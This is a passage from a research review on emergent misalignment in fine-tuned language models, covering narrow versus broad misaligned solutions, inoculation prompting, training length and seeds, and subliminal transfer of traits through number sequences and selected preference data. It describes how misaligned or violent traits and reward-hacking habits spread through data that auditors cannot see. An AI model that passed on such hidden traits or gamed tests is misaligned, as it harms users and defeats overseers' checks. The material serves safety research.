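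A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the model. If $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the trained parameters, rescaling them to a chosen size $c$ gives the loss

$$L_{\text{medical}}\!\left(c\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\right)$$

The researchers computed this over a range of sizes. The narrow solution typically needed a larger size to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the broad solution's. This held for all three kinds of change.

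Stability is resistance to noise. To test it, the researchers replaced the trained parameters with

$$\mathbf{v}' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbf{v} + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is random noise perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. If $\mathbf{y}$ has the same length as $\mathbf{v}$, the total length does not change. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the new parameters have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the old ones. At every noise level and for every kind of change, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.

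The researchers also started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The steering vector and the adapters all reverted to the broad solution, and the model became generally misaligned again.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the medical data, while the penalised version also has to satisfy the penalty. One would therefore expect the penalised version to end with a higher medical loss, and the narrow solution to move at least somewhat once the penalty is removed. It is more informative that the narrow solution does worse even when both solutions have their best size, and that it moves to general misalignment when it could have found a better way of giving bad advice on medicine alone. In a related test, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* varied the learning schedule and found no clearly better-aligned solution with a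 similar or lower training loss.

A narrow solution learned without any penalty would make a fairer comparison, and the researchers did find one. Training a rank-1 adapter repeatedly on about four examples, or a rank-32 adapter on 15 to 25, could produce a narrowly misaligned model. But it gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all of its misaligned answers were in Mandarin. Soligo also found that an adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 could learn a narrow solution, again with little bad medical advice. Both results fit the view that narrow misalignment is possible but hard to learn well.

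The later paper also found that, for the same size of change, the broad solution affects the model's predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one does. This suggests that pretraining had already made general misalignment an important concept. The earlier update is consistent with this. It found that the broad solution had about twice the narrow solution's KL divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions. Neither finding explains how pretraining made misalignment such a unified concept.

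In slides for a talk on this work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested them as predictors. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, might supply part of that basis. *Patterning* (2026) uses a quantity from this theory called the local learning coefficient, here written $\kappa$, which measures the complexity of a solution. Among solutions with the same loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lowest $\kappa$. More generally, it favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

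$$nL + \kappa \log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $n$ is the number of examples. With 6,000 examples, a solution whose coefficient was lower by 10 would be preferred even if its average loss were higher by up to about 0.0145. Fine-tuning by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the preference may not carry over exactly. Estimating $\kappa$ for the narrow and broad medical models would show whether the theory agrees with the simpler measures.

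It is also unclear how far the comparison extends beyond advice. The slides include a model trained on insecure code among those with closely similar misalignment directions, but Li and colleagues found no such similarity between medical advice and insecure code in Olmo. If the broad solution for code is different, its efficiency and stability need separate measurements.

### How "always misaligned" can fit the data better

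A rule without conditions might be simpler than one with a condition, but it is less clear why it should fit medical data better, since both rules produce bad advice on every medical question. A reader of the research update raised this point, and Turner replied with a possible explanation based on the shape of the loss.

A model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to recognise them. If it occasionally fails to recognise one, it gives the bad answer in the training data a very low probability, and the loss $-\log p$ becomes very large. A model that always misbehaves avoids this loss because it doesn't have to tell medical questions from others.

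Suppose the unconditional model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.90. The conditional model gives 0.95 to the 95 percent of questions that it recognises as medical and 0.01 to the other 5 percent. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903. But the losses are

$$-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.01 \approx 0.28$$

so the conditional model has more than twice the loss, although it does better on 19 questions out of 20. Complete failures aren't necessary for this effect. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95 percent sure which rule applies would give the bad answer a somewhat lower probability than a model that never has to decide.

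The reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. A slightly too broad condition would avoid the large losses on the training data and still leave the model's choice of dinner guests unaffected. This is a good objection, and it suggests that the difficulty lies more in learning the condition than in how well a finished version would work. The reader suggested that training may reach a good version of a simple rule sooner than a good version of a more complicated one.

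Another participant pointed out that GPT-4o had generated the bad advice under a short system prompt to be subtly misaligned. Imitating that prompt's effect may be easier than learning an arbitrary condition, because a change of character applies to every input, while learning a condition means finding how the answer depends on the input. Turner presented the argument about the loss as a hypothesis, and the update does not report losses on individual questions.

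Such measurements could test the hypothesis. If it is right, narrowly misaligned models should have their largest losses on training questions that are only marginally medical. The link Li and colleagues found between distance and malice also suggests that "always misaligned" overstates the broad solution, which seems to lie between an unconditional rule and a rule for one topic.

### What a list of covered features leaves out

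The two explanations are compatible. Geometry could determine which harmful features are within easy reach of the training data, and ease of learning could determine whether training makes use of them. But geometry alone doesn't seem to make narrow misalignment hard. Take a toxic feature with a similarity of 0.209 to the target feature. The shortest push that strengthens the target by the same amount without moving the toxic feature is longer only by a factor of

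$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.209^2}} \approx 1.02$$

Avoiding spillover into this one feature would therefore require a change about 2 percent larger. Avoiding many toxic features at once would require a larger increase, but the loss in ordinary fine-tuning has no term that rewards avoiding any of them.

The model returned to broad misalignment after the researchers removed the penalty, which suggests that the harmful feature helps the model fit the training data. If the feature were only a by-product, a model that had already learned to give bad medical advice without it would gain little from adding it. The test isn't decisive, because the narrow model still had some medical loss to remove, and further training on the same task could have caused broad misalignment as a side effect. OpenAI's finding that steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona lowers its loss on bad advice is more direct evidence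 that the feature helps.

That finding also suggests a way to partly predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset will have broad effects. Before any fine-tuning, someone could measure how much shifting the model slightly towards a known persona reduces the loss on that dataset. This would estimate how much the broad solution helps, but not how well a narrow one could do.

A coverage list records which features the data activate, but not the angles or the losses. Spillover depends on the directions of those features, on which of them training strengthens, and on nearby harmful features that may not be on the list. An auditor could look up the directions in the SAE's dictionary. With a threshold of zero, however, the list might contain thousands of features, and it would not show which ones training would strengthen, because that depends on how the sample answers differ from what the model would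 otherwise have written.

Efficiency and stability have even less to do with coverage, because they describe how the loss responds to changes in the model's parameters. Soligo and Turner's two medical models learned from the same kind of bad advice, so a coverage list for that advice would be no help in distinguishing them. One was trained with a penalty that used other text only to keep the model's existing behaviour in place, and it gave no misaligned answers to general questions. The other gave misaligned answers about 40 percent of the time.

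## Why datasets with similar feature coverage produce different models

Soligo and Turner had to add a penalty to get two such different models from the same kind of medical advice. Other researchers have changed how broadly a model misbehaves by having a different author write the answers, adding one line above them, or stopping training early. Some of their results also show the reverse of the earlier cases, where behaviour changed on topics that the data did not cover. A dataset can activate and even strengthen features known to cause misalignment without producing a model that is both coherent and misaligned.

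### Tracing persona features to web pages

Vetter and colleagues found that datasets with similar feature coverage can produce different models. They fine-tuned each of four open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and separately on harmless advice about the same subject. Misalignment rates were 17 to 35 percent after the harmful advice and below 0.5 percent after the harmless advice.

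To find the features responsible, the team compared each model's two fine-tuned versions with each other, whereas OpenAI had compared fine-tuned GPT-4o with the original. If training on any medical text raises a feature, that feature rises by a similar amount in both versions, so the comparison shows little difference in it.

Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no evident connection to alignment and responded to things like the layout of a conversation. The strongest feature the team chose for steering was one in Gemma 3 that responded to attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil". Steering an aligned Gemma 3 towards it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning the same model never produced more than 35 percent. The strongest features in the other three models made between 16 and 35 percent of answers misaligned. The size of a feature's increase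 did not predict how much misalignment it caused when used for steering. The Gemma 3 feature ranked between 87th and 120th by size of increase, depending on the subject.

The models' pretraining data are not public, so the researchers looked for the origins of these features in a million web pages from an open pretraining corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. They ranked the pages by each feature's mean activation over the page, a stricter test than the one in FAC, where a single token is enough to cover a feature. The top pages for the Gemma 3 feature were mostly about villains. Pages for other features included first-person accounts of abuse, reports about vigilantes that present harm as self-defence, and political blogs. Features for sarcasm responded to mockery on almost any subject.

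Fine-tuning on these pages also usually strengthened the features, as an auditor could have predicted from coverage. In each of 23 runs, the team trained a model on the 1,000 top pages for one of its features. The feature rose in 21 runs, and in eight of those its increase was among the 200 largest.

### Human-written pages and model-written answers

Vetter and colleagues turned web pages into training examples for three of the features, but training on these examples did not produce the misalignment. They filtered the 50,000 highest-ranked pages for quality and harmful content, had a language model write a question that each page could answer, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version of the dataset, GPT-4o mini removed leftover web clutter but preserved the page's content, tone and meaning. In the other, it used the page only as a starting point for a new question and answer. As a control,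 they built the same kinds of dataset from randomly chosen pages.

The table gives misalignment rates after training on 1,000 examples at the higher of the two learning rates the team used for every dataset. The share of incoherent answers is in brackets.

| Training text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, from pages that activate the feature | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Model-written, from the same pages | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
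| Human-written, from random pages | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| Model-written, from random pages | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

The model-written pairs also worked across models. Gemma 2, trained on pairs from Gemma 3's villain pages, reached 10.8 percent, with only 5 percent of answers incoherent.

The misalignment rates are hard to compare directly because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, about 9 percent of Gemma 2's were misaligned after training on the human-written text and about 7 percent after training on the model-written pairs. For Gemma 3, the figures were about 7 and 12 percent. At a tenth of the learning rate, 500 human-written examples left both models mostly coherent, with less than 1 percent of answers misaligned, but 1,000 model-written pairs also produced only 2.1 percent at that rate. The more robust finding is that stronger training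 on human-written text made the models incoherent before it made them clearly misaligned, while stronger training on the pairs did not.

The choice of pages also mattered. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high after training on pairs based on the selected pages as after training on pairs based on random ones. The team concludes that the content accounts for the larger share of the effect. That fits the Gemma 3 results, but in Gemma 2 the rate of misaligned answers with random pages was 60 percent of the rate with selected pages. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuned model, so the exact shares are uncertain.

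The human-written pages also had questions in front of them, so adding a question is not enough to cause misalignment. The remaining possible causes are the way an assistant addresses a user and the phrasing typical of language models. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. Asking people to write harmful answers to the same questions would help separate the effects of address and phrasing, but the team has not done this.

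Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in GPT-4o models they trained on flawed human-written data. After they excluded models that gave too many incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1 percent for every dataset, including one of 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code repositories. Those functions and the synthetic insecure code probably both activate features for security vulnerabilities, though nobody has checked. The two datasets differ in more than whether humans wrote the code, because the repository functions also lacked their surrounding context and the programmers who wrote them had presumably made honest mistakes.

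None of these experiments compares two complete coverage scores. Vetter's team measured the selected features on the source pages but did not report their activation on the finished pairs. The finished datasets may activate the features less than the top pages, because mean activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the 1,000th and the 30,000th page. This drop can't easily explain the difference between the two versions, because both came from the same pages.

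### One added instruction

Adding one sentence to the prompts can change what a model learns from the same answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used three datasets that misalign GPT-4.1: one of insecure code, one of reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose), and one of unpopular tastes in art and music. They placed the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. On all three datasets, models trained with this prompt were much less misaligned than models trained without it, but they kept the narrow behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the added prompt reduced misalignment in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from about 20 percent to about 3 percent.

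The prompt's effect depends on its meaning. For insecure code, a prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked. A nearly identical prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. In another test, half the examples were insecure code with a trigger in the request, and half were secure code without one. A prompt calling the assistant evil did little here, but one describing an assistant that is evil only when the request contains an unusual token worked, even without naming the token.

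Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the flawed answers less surprising. Suppose a model gives a token of insecure code a probability of 0.05 under its ordinary prompt and 0.60 under a prompt that describes the model as malicious. The slope of the loss, which is the probability minus 1, shrinks from −0.95 to −0.40, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change.

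In a simpler experiment, the team showed that a model can retain mainly the trait that its training prompts did not request. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in capitalised English 75 percent of the time under a new prompt with an instruction to be concise. When the training prompts included an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in ordinary Spanish 96 percent of the time. The proportions varied with the test prompt. The model trained with the Spanish instruction produced capitalised English only 35 percent of the time when the prompt just described it as a helpful assistant.

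The effect of an instruction can also depend on what the model has already learned. The researchers first taught Qwen to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made the model speak German as Bob too.

Feature coverage could be misleading for inoculated data. Tan's team did not run an SAE over the examples, but a system prompt calling the assistant evil would very likely activate persona features more than the original dataset does. An auditor who counted those features might rate the inoculated dataset as more dangerous, although it produces the safer model. Leaving the system prompt out of the count might not solve this, because the activations on an answer depend on the text before it.

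In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on data that combine a useful skill with a bad habit. In one case, they trained Qwen2-7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected result, and they added requests for such programs to the training prompts. With two of the four wordings of the request, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, even though every training example hard-coded the result. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding C#, performed much worse.

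Instructions that drew out the bad habit more strongly before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests. The fifth failed because the Qwen2 base model did not follow the instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it was, even though two such similar instructions probably activate many of the same features.

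Inoculation may hide a behaviour as well as prevent it. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from inoculated insecure-code models by using a system prompt about writing code. A prompt about teaching cybersecurity had a similar effect on models trained with the teaching version of the insecure code. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven set-ups and attributes some of the apparent benefit to models linking what they learn to the wording of the training prompts. Rephrasing those prompts weakened the link but brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim, even if they stopped endorsing it. The added instruction clearly changes the effect of training, but a low misalignment rate under one test prompt may overstate the protection.

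### Longer and shorter answers

Rao and colleagues found a less obvious influence while studying whether a model can move back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of 6,000 financial questions that already had risky answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the safe advice seemed to have made the model resistant.

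The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. After the team rewrote the safe answers to a similar length while keeping their meaning, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. Much of the apparent resistance had come from the difference in form. The team saw similar trends with medical advice. But shortening an answer can also remove explanations and caveats, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of length.

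In earlier work on realignment, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao's experiment gives no direct reason to doubt that finding, but it suggests that researchers doing similar studies should compare answer lengths before drawing conclusions about how deep or lasting a change is.

A binary coverage score might be higher for the long answers than for the short ones because a longer answer has more chances to activate any given feature at least once. If an SAE keeps 20 features active per token, a 100-token answer has 2,000 activations and a 300-token answer has 6,000. An auditor could not tell from a difference caused by length whether risky advice could misalign the model again.

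Tone had a smaller effect in OpenAI's experiments. Subtly incorrect advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice on the same questions. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent.

### The model, the random seed and the length of training

Identical data can also produce different results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code. Each model completed 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers counted a model as misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure version. This comparison accounts for damage that any fine-tuning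 on code might do.

Fine-tuning the same model on the same dataset can produce different results with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run. Any coverage score would be identical across these runs. Only two of the 12 open models were misaligned with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B lost 1.0 and 1.2. Three others were misaligned with only one seed. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, lost 2.1 points with one seed and a statistically insignificant 1.0 with the other.

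Larger models tended to lose more alignment, with a correlation of 0.67 that was mostly due to models with over 200 billion parameters. But smaller models can also become misaligned. Training on harmful advice misaligned all four models that Vetter's team tested, each of which had 27 billion parameters or fewer. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment in all 12 models that they trained on reckless medical advice.

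Results for the same model can conflict. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test, gpt-oss 20B scored about one point better after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. Minegishi and colleagues had found that the same model gave far more misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. The two teams used different training procedures and different tests, so a model's apparent resistance may partly result from how it was trained and tested.

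Stopping training on insecure code early avoided detectable misalignment while preserving most of the task learning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the task after eight of about 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. Across the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint retained 93 percent of the task on average. Five retained at least 90 percent, and the other two retained 75 and 87 percent. A checkpoint counted as safe if the test detected no significant difference from secure code, so the test could have missed a small effect.

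Eight steps of 128 examples use 1,024 examples, about a fifth of the dataset. With a threshold of zero, those examples probably cover most of the features that the whole dataset covers, although the researchers did not measure this. They had no access to intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they kept the training data the same and lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of its default. The alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model retained 97.7 percent of its performance on the task.

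Early stopping did not work as well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared when the models had learned only 39 percent of the task on average, and no model could retain 90 percent of the task while staying aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between reckless medical advice and test questions about safety and harm. But the advice may actually teach the broad behaviour sooner, which would fit Soligo and Turner's finding that narrow misalignment is hard to learn from medical data. The code results, by contrast, suggest that a model can learn a narrow task first and generalise the behaviour later.

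The order in which these changes appear also varies between runs. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, 13 combinations of model and seed became less truthful after fine-tuning on insecure code. Early stopping prevented this in 11. In one of the two failures, a run of Llama-3.1-70B, the last checkpoint with intact truthfulness had learned none of the task.

### What a binary score would register

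The table compares these factors with a binary score such as the one Li and colleagues use. Only Vetter's team measured the activation of relevant features on training text. "Same data" means the scores must be equal because the model and the full dataset are unchanged. "Implied" marks an inference that nobody has tested with a coverage score.

| Factor | Study | Held fixed | Varied | Would a binary score differ? | Basis |
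|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship and form | Vetter and colleagues | Model and source pages | Cleaned-up human text or model-written pairs | Probably not for the selected feature | Measured on source pages; implied for final datasets |
| Framing | Tan and colleagues | Model, requests and answers | System prompt | Possibly, with more persona features in the safer dataset | Implied |
| Framing | Wichers and colleagues | Model, tasks and answers | Instruction within the request | Possibly, but not reliably in line with the effect | Implied |
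| Answer length | Rao and colleagues | Model, questions and intended meaning | Length of the safe answers | Possibly, because longer answers activate more features | Implied |
| Model | Schreiber and Goldstein | Code examples and adapter rank | Model family and size | Scores are not directly comparable, because each model has its own features | Not measured |
| Random seed | Schreiber and Goldstein | Model and dataset | Seed | No | Same data |
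| Training length | Schreiber and Goldstein | Model and dataset | Stopping point | No for the full dataset; probably little for the examples used | Same data; implied for the examples used |
| Learning rate | Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and dataset | Learning rate | No | Same data |

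## Traits passed on by data that does not appear to contain them

An expert could see the vulnerabilities in the insecure code, and anyone could see the instruction added to the inoculated datasets. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a model acquires a trait from data that show no sign of it, such as lists of three-digit numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Other work has found hidden effects in ordinary preference data, and broad changes of persona after training on harmless facts or tastes. In each case, the trait might be missing from the features the data activate, or it might be present but too faint or too spread out to push an SAE feature above its threshold.

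### Number sequences from a model with a trait

The experiment uses two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, gets a trait, usually from a system prompt telling it that it loves cats. Researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and keep only the replies that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on those requests and replies, without the teacher's system prompt. The student names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

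Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 examples per dataset. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent, depending on the rank of the adapter. That student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and its rate fell to 12.9 percent in tests without the prompt. When the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9 percent. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

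Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, because it disappeared under full fine-tuning. A later reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, found that it also appears under full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and far more data (up to a million examples). Training on 10,000 examples for 40 epochs worked less well than training on 25,800 different examples for two epochs. The student therefore seems to need many different number sequences, which suggests that each one carries very little of the trait.

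The trait can also be harmful. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) describes models that picked up violent tendencies from other models' data, although the data contained no references to violence.

Several checks make it unlikely that the filter missed some hints of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud's team could not identify the trait by having another language model judge the data. A model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt could not identify it either. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect.

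### Why the student needs the same starting point

The most informative control changes the student's base model. *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, reports that data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained an ordinary reference to cats, perhaps extra nines for a cat's nine lives, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to pick it up too.

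Cloud's team also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta\theta_T$ that lowers its loss on some trait. The student then takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, so with a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$ the student's step is $\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$, and

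$$\langle \Delta\theta_S, \Delta\theta_T\rangle \approx \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's step cannot be negative. Because the teacher's step lowered the loss on the trait, the student's step lowers it too, or at worst leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two models started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would reflect every difference between them, and the inner product could be negative.

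The theorem determines the sign of the effect but not its size. If the outputs that the student copies hardly depend on the part of the teacher that changed, the student picks up almost none of the change. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) taught small image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only their outputs on handwritten digits. A simple network passed on about 41 percent of the confusion, while convolutional networks passed on almost none.

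The theorem also covers only one training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the gradient alignment is not guaranteed to last through longer training, though its experiments on a small digit classifier suggest that it can.

A teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait hardly transferred. The animals that steering could make Qwen prefer were mostly those it could learn to prefer from numbers, with a correlation of 0.75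 across 16 animals. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank's team about prompted teachers. Their students imitated the teacher's vector only if the teacher had been steered, and they could not pass on the preference by training a single steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers. The conflict may arise partly because Blank's team computed vectors from the system prompt that expressed love for an animal, while Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests for information about it.

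### Looking for the trait in the numbers

The trait is in the data in a statistical sense. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce a set of number sequences it had already written. They first optimised a string of artificial tokens, then had the model put that string into words. Of the 20 prompts recovered this way, 18 named the right animal. Seven other search methods never produced a prompt that named it.

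The method also recovered the animal from datasets that had little effect on students based on Llama 3. Adding 16 arbitrary tokens to the system prompt, or training only the input token embeddings, was enough to make those students learn the preference. The datasets therefore contained the trait, but the usual training procedure had failed to transfer it.

The trait may not appear among the features that the data activate. Hadley and Gultepe ran an untrained model on 512 examples from a teacher steered towards an animal and 512 from an ordinary teacher, and compared the average activations. The difference did not align with the animal's direction, and steering the model with it had no coherent effect on the model's preferences. They found no sign of the trait in the activations for prompted teachers either. This is a problem for any forecast that relies on mean activations, such as the one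 Wang, Xu and colleagues made for insecure code.

An average could still obscure a feature that is active in only a few places. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Leaving these positions out of the loss mostly removed the effect. FAC uses the highest activation in each text, so it would detect an animal feature that was active at just one of them. Using an SAE to compare the teacher's numbers with ordinary numbers at each position would show whether any such feature is active, but Hadley and Gultepe did not use an SAE.

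That comparison can be expected to find little, because the activations a model uses to predict a number come from the text before it and are the same whichever number the teacher produced. The number does affect the loss at that position, and therefore the direction of training, so gradients might reveal what activations do not. For steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe found that the average gradient aligned with the animal's direction, clearly in Gemma 2B and more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. They could identify the direction only because they already had a list of animal directions to compare with the gradient. For prompted teachers, the gradients showed nothing useful.

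Blank and colleagues likewise describe the gradient signal as small but consistent. It was so small that the student learned the trait with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, where a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. A coverage score could not reflect the choice of optimiser, any more than the learning rate or the random seed.

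Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animal without using a teacher. They fine-tuned the models on uniformly random numbers but left some of the numbers out of the loss, choosing them by their estimated effect on the favourite animal. The model reads the same text whichever numbers count towards the loss, so every feature has the same activation in all versions of the dataset, and the trait is actually absent from the data's features. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked best differed between models and even between random seeds.

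It is still unclear how a number becomes linked to an animal. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests that a model has too few dimensions to keep all its tokens separate, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. But Schrodi's team found that the trait still transfers when training uses only numbers without such a link. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the numbers depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened the effect.

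Some traces do show up in simple statistics. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed eleven small models and found that a preference for dogs transferred better as the first numbers in the teacher's replies became less varied. An auditor could notice the reduced variety without having any reason to suspect a preference for dogs. Even an auditor who knew the teacher's trait might not be able to predict the student's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

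### Small correlations in ordinary preference data

Number sequences from a biased teacher are an artificial kind of dataset. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, argue that ordinary datasets can carry hidden effects as well. They start from an approximation for the probability that a model gives a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$:

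$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r)\rangle$$

Here $\phi$ turns the system prompt into a vector of roughly 10,000 numbers, and $\psi$ does the same for the prompt and response together. The approximation is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is linear in each vector. If $\varnothing$ stands for an empty system prompt, then adding $s$ changes the log-probability of a response by about

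$$\langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\ \psi(p, r)\rangle$$

The difference $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ is the direction of the behaviour that $s$ calls for. A response unrelated to owls usually still has a small positive or negative component along the direction for loving owls.

The account also assumes that fine-tuning leaves $\psi$ almost unchanged and mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default state, in the direction of the training examples' combined vectors. Syla and Li (2026) set out this assumption in full in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes that share the paper's title. Small components can therefore add up. Suppose each of 10,000 examples has a component of 0.01 along the owl direction, always with the same sign, and a component of 0.1 along some other direction, with a random sign. The owl components add up to 100, while the others mostly cancel, leaving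 a total of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. Training on the whole dataset therefore moves the model further along the owl direction than along the other, even though each example's owl component is ten times smaller.

The same reasoning applies to the number sequences. Responses from a model with system prompt $s$ are, on average, more probable with $s$ than without it. Before any filtering, the average gain in log-probability equals the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the average loss on the numbers was 0.523 with an empty system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt, a gain of 0.113.

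To test the theory, Aden-Ali's team took a standard preference dataset. They used a model to score how well each pair of answers agreed with a chosen system prompt, kept the pairs with the highest scores, and fine-tuned other models on these without the system prompt. Shetty, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes three kinds of hidden effect:

- After training on pairs that never mentioned a particular animal, models brought the animal up in answers on other subjects. One answer about household budgets warned of an elephant in the bushes.
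- After training on text entirely in English, models answered in another language.
- After training on pairs selected with a prompt about an evil ruler, models gave more misaligned answers.

The selected pairs also affected models from other families. Hu's team repeated the selection for sycophancy and misalignment, keeping 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. In five student models, the selected pairs strengthened the chosen trait more than a random selection did.

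The theory predicts this transfer between families if different models have similar $\psi$ vectors. But number sequences usually fail to transfer traits between families, so the similarity must hold for ordinary text and not for numbers. This could be because preference pairs carry faint traces of meaning that many models respond to, while the effect of the numbers depends on arbitrary details of one model's weights. Some of the selected pairs may also contain the trait in a form that a careful reader could find, since it is harder to remove every trace of flattery or cruelty from a dataset than every mention of elephants.

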